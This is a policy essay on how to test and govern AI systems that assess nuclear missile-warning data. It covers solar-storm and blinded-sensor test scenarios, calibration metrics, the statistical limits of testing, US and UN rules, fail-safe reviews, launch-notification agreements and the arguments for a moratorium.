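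Solar storms need a separate test. Developers would train a model with every storm recording removed from the data, then test it on a storm. A model that stays 99 per cent confident through its first storm may well do the same in other kinds of disturbance that nobody has recorded. Testers should also run storm tests with the observatories' reports cut off, to check that the software doesn't treat a missing report as a sign of a quiet Sun.

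Some test scenarios have to be real attacks that begin by blinding the sensors. The radars go dark, nothing happens for several minutes, and then a satellite detects launches. In the hardest version, the attack comes during a real solar burst, so the outage has an innocent cause but the missiles are real. If the tests left these scenarios out, a developer could improve the false-alarm score just by making the software less likely to report an attack.

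### What to measure

Each of the obvious measures can mislead if testers use it alone.

| Measure | What testers count | How a poor system could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| False attack assessments | Harmless scenarios that it reports as attacks | By never reporting an attack |
| Missed attacks | Real attacks that it reports as "no attack" | By treating every alarm as an attack |
| Calibration by sensor health | Whether its probabilities match outcomes, separately for working, impaired and blind sensors | By giving the same uninformative probability every time |
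| Correct abstentions | How often it declines when the data can't support an answer, and how often it answers when they can | By always declining, if testers count only the first |
| Crew performance | Decisions by crews with the system and crews without it | By facing scenarios too easy for anyone to get wrong |

Breaking down calibration results by sensor health matters because the overall average can hide errors in the conditions that matter here, when sensors are impaired. Suppose a system gives a 90 per cent probability of attack in each of 1,000 scenarios, and 900 of them are attacks. Overall, its calibration looks perfect. But suppose the sensors were working in 900 of the scenarios, of which 855 were attacks, and impaired in the other 100, of which 45 were. The right figure was 95 per cent with working sensors but 45 per cent with impaired ones, half what the system gave.

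The correct probability of an attack also depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half the scenarios are attacks, a system that rightly assumes real attacks are very rare will give probabilities that look far too low. Testers can tell the system the base rate in the test, or score its likelihood ratios instead.

Because testers know which sensors they have disabled, they can work out beforehand what a perfect analyst could have concluded from the others, and mark the system's abstentions against that.

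The most important test compares the decisions of crews working with and without the AI, because an accurate system could still make its crew's decisions worse. Testers should assign crews to these groups at random. A third group could have a display of sensor health but no AI assessment, which would show whether any benefit came from the AI's judgement or just from knowing which sensors were blind.

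Such a trial would be hard to make large enough. Testers would need about 50 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Tao's experiment (31 against 9 per cent), and nearly 500 to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 9 to 4.5 per cent. There are few professional warning crews, so each would have to judge many scenarios, and crews that saw an apparent nuclear attack every half hour would soon start to expect one.

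### What testing can't settle

If a system passes n independent tests in a row, its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. A system that detected all of 300 staged attacks would therefore be expected, with the same confidence, to miss fewer than about 1 per cent of attacks like those.

False alarms are much harder to test. In the earlier two-sensor example, two alarms justified 99 per cent confidence only if shared false alarms occurred less than once in 100 million hours. Showing that would take 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a shared false alarm. A computer could simulate those hours quickly, but this would measure the simulation's false-alarm rate, which may differ from that of the real sensors.

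The staged attacks have a similar weakness, because planners have no real nuclear attack to copy and would have to base them on their own expectations. Having several teams write attacks separately would help a little.

No test can include a shared failure that nobody has thought of, but testers can roughly estimate how many are missing. Suppose one team lists 20 possible causes of shared failure and another, working separately, lists 25, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's causes, so it probably found about half of all causes, which suggests a total of 50. Together the teams have found 35, leaving about 15 unknown. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate of 15 is probably too low, because both teams will have read the same accident reports and will tend to miss the same things.

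Secrecy limits who can check the results. A list of faults that fool the system would be useful to an enemy, so outsiders will probably never see it. Testers with security clearances who don't answer to the developer would have to do the checking. In the Pentagon, the natural candidate is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. This year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

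Software updates can invalidate earlier test results. A retrained model may make different mistakes even if its design and average accuracy stay the same. An unchanged model may also make different mistakes after an update to the radar software that supplies its data. Testers would need to rerun the whole set of scenarios after every significant change anywhere in the system. They would also need to keep some scenarios hidden from developers, who would otherwise gradually tune the system to pass the ones they know.

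### Who decides, and what they are told

The main American statute is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which sets out the *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence* in strategic deterrence. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. It also describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early warning networks, but sets no standard for what those networks report.

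The executive branch's policy goes further on paper. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026, in slightly different words. The word "informing" brings warning within the policy. But the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces "in the loop" to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a person must select and authorise specific targets. A warning system has no targets to authorise, so an officer who passed on an AI's false assessment without checking it would arguably still be a human in the loop.

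Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it applies to weapon systems, which do not include software that advises officers about incoming missiles.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is valuable as the two countries' only joint declaration on the subject, but it doesn't mention how that decision is informed, so either country could comply while giving its leader a completely automated assessment.

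The closest international text is Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Its preamble warns that AI could produce "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs" and shorten the time for a response. But its operative paragraphs only demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out AI that independently initiates a decision to use nuclear weapons. They don't address how accurate a warning must be or how a system should report a blind sensor.

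The resolution isn't binding, and most of the states it is aimed at opposed it. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Opponents seem to have objected mainly to the nuclear subject. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in committee a month earlier, only five states opposed a broader resolution on military AI and five abstained. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* also argues that rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons limit the resolution.

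95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control, another demand about who decides.

| Rule | Status | Who decides | Quality of what they are told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | US law, as a statement of policy | People must act to carry out the President's decision | No standard |
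| US nuclear policy, 2022 and 2026 | Executive policy | Humans inform and execute the decision | Human involvement, but no standard of accuracy |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Human judgement over the use of force | Testing, but only for weapons |
| Biden–Xi statement | Political commitment | Humans | Not mentioned |
| Resolution 80/23 | Non-binding | Humans control and oversee command systems | A concern in the preamble only |

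The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027, now in Congress, would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon and create a repository of system failures and near misses. It largely follows Senators Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Coons-Reed bill has several provisions that a warning system needs. It would require the Pentagon to take "deliberate steps to ensure accuracy", watch for changes in data inputs that could cause a failure, and retest software after changes.

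It is doubtful that any of that would apply to missile warning. The Coons–Reed bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The exemption appears in a list of types of autonomous weapon, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover AI that only gives advice, but reading it to cover such AI is at least as natural. Each approval would also last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant", and developers could easily describe a retrained model that way. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the defence act by 15 October, but the Senate's had only got through committee.

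Other American rules touch on AI quality but were not written for strategic warning. The defence act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, as LawAI notes. Its section 6602 makes intelligence agencies track how well their AI works, and ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* adds that this includes documenting the AI's limitations and where its data came from. This could help indirectly, because warning officers also rely on intelligence. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) is the most direct attempt to regulate what people see. It would require AI recommendations to be either understandable to humans or visibly labelled as the product of a "black box". Such a label would warn an officer to be careful but would not show whether the radar had failed.

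### Fail-safe reviews

*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Isabelle Williams, Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) proposes using fail-safe reviews to fill this gap without waiting for a treaty. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

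Williams argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient. AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and decision support, so it can shape what leaders believe well before they decide anything. If leaders depend on AI assessments, or have to use AI to keep up, the meaning of human control becomes unclear. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but Williams thinks those assumptions may no longer hold. The people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

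The proposed review is well suited to finding shared failures because it would cover the whole system. It could reveal that a satellite feed, a radar feed and an AI model all rely on the same clock or the same training data, which separate tests of each would miss. But a government reviewing itself in secret may be too lenient, and a review every few years can't keep up with software that changes every few months. The review would work best if it also checked that someone was rerunning the tests between reviews.

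### Information from the other side

Agreements between states can supply information from outside a country's own sensors, which no software test can do. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. This commitment would be useful in a solar storm. If both governments reported that their radars had lost sensitivity at the same moment, each would have good evidence that the other wasn't jamming it.

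Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of ICBM and SLBM launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep doing so after it suspended the New START arms treaty. More than 130 countries have joined the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement that also covers space rockets. China hasn't joined, but it gave the United States some notice before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024.

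Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket launch apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. Software could prevent this by checking each new track against a database of announced launches. The matching would have to be strict, because an attacker could announce a research rocket and launch a missile instead. The software should use each notice to explain only one object, and only if that object leaves the announced place at the announced time and flies in the announced direction.

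The most ambitious scheme was a permanent centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share launch data from their warning systems. Officers from both countries had sat together in Colorado over the new year of 2000, watching for false warnings caused by the millennium computer bug. That June, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open the Moscow centre, named the Joint Data Exchange Center. It never opened, at first because of disputes over taxes and legal liability, and later because relations were too poor.

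Such a centre would also help during a solar radio burst, though its founders probably weren't thinking of that. One country's radars may be on the night side and working normally while the other's are swamped, so Russian data would be a more independent check on American radars than another American radar in the same sunlight. But the United States could hardly rely on Russia to say that no Russian missiles were coming. Russian data would be more believable about a third country's launch, or about the state of the Sun, which other observatories could confirm.

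### Should AI stay out of warning assessment for now?

Some people who doubt that testing can ever be good enough favour a moratorium on using AI to judge whether an attack is under way. They can point out that nobody has shown how such a model behaves when its sensors fail together, and that one bad assessment could be irreversible. The software would also be hard to remove once crews and procedures depend on it. None of the rules above imposes a moratorium, and the UN resolution is written on the assumption that some command systems will include AI.

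One argument against requiring such tests is that the delay would leave the existing system's faults in place. Software could have caught the June 1980 error almost at once, and it might recognise a solar burst sooner than an officer who has to telephone a forecaster. If false alarms carry even a small risk of war, each year without better fault detection prolongs that risk.

A rough calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of war by false alarm is 1 per cent a year, that a sound AI system would cut it to 0.5 per cent, and that one with a hidden flaw would raise it to 2 per cent. If the chance of a flaw is one in five, using the system now lowers the expected risk by 0.2 percentage points a year:

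0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

If a two-year pause let testers find any flaw, they would reject a flawed system, and the expected reduction would be 0.4 points a year after that. Four years after the pause began, the total reduction would equal what would have been achieved without it. If testing found nothing, the pause would lose two years of the smaller benefit, 0.4 points in all. The case for a pause therefore depends largely on whether it would produce evidence, and a moratorium with a funded test programme is much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

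A narrower pause looks better still. Governments could keep AI assessments of attack off the warning displays while allowing software that checks sensors and messages. Engineers could run the assessment models in the background and compare their output with what crews decided and what actually happened. This would produce years of records from real storms and rocket launches, though none from an attack.

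The two kinds of software aren't entirely distinct, because a monitor's mistakes can also mislead officers about an attack. A monitor therefore needs the same tests before officers rely on it.

Rivals also could not easily verify a pause, since satellites cannot detect software and no government will open its warning computers to inspectors. Each would have to trust the others. That matters less than with most weapons, because a country that keeps an untested model out of its warning system is safer from its own false alarms even if no one else does the same.
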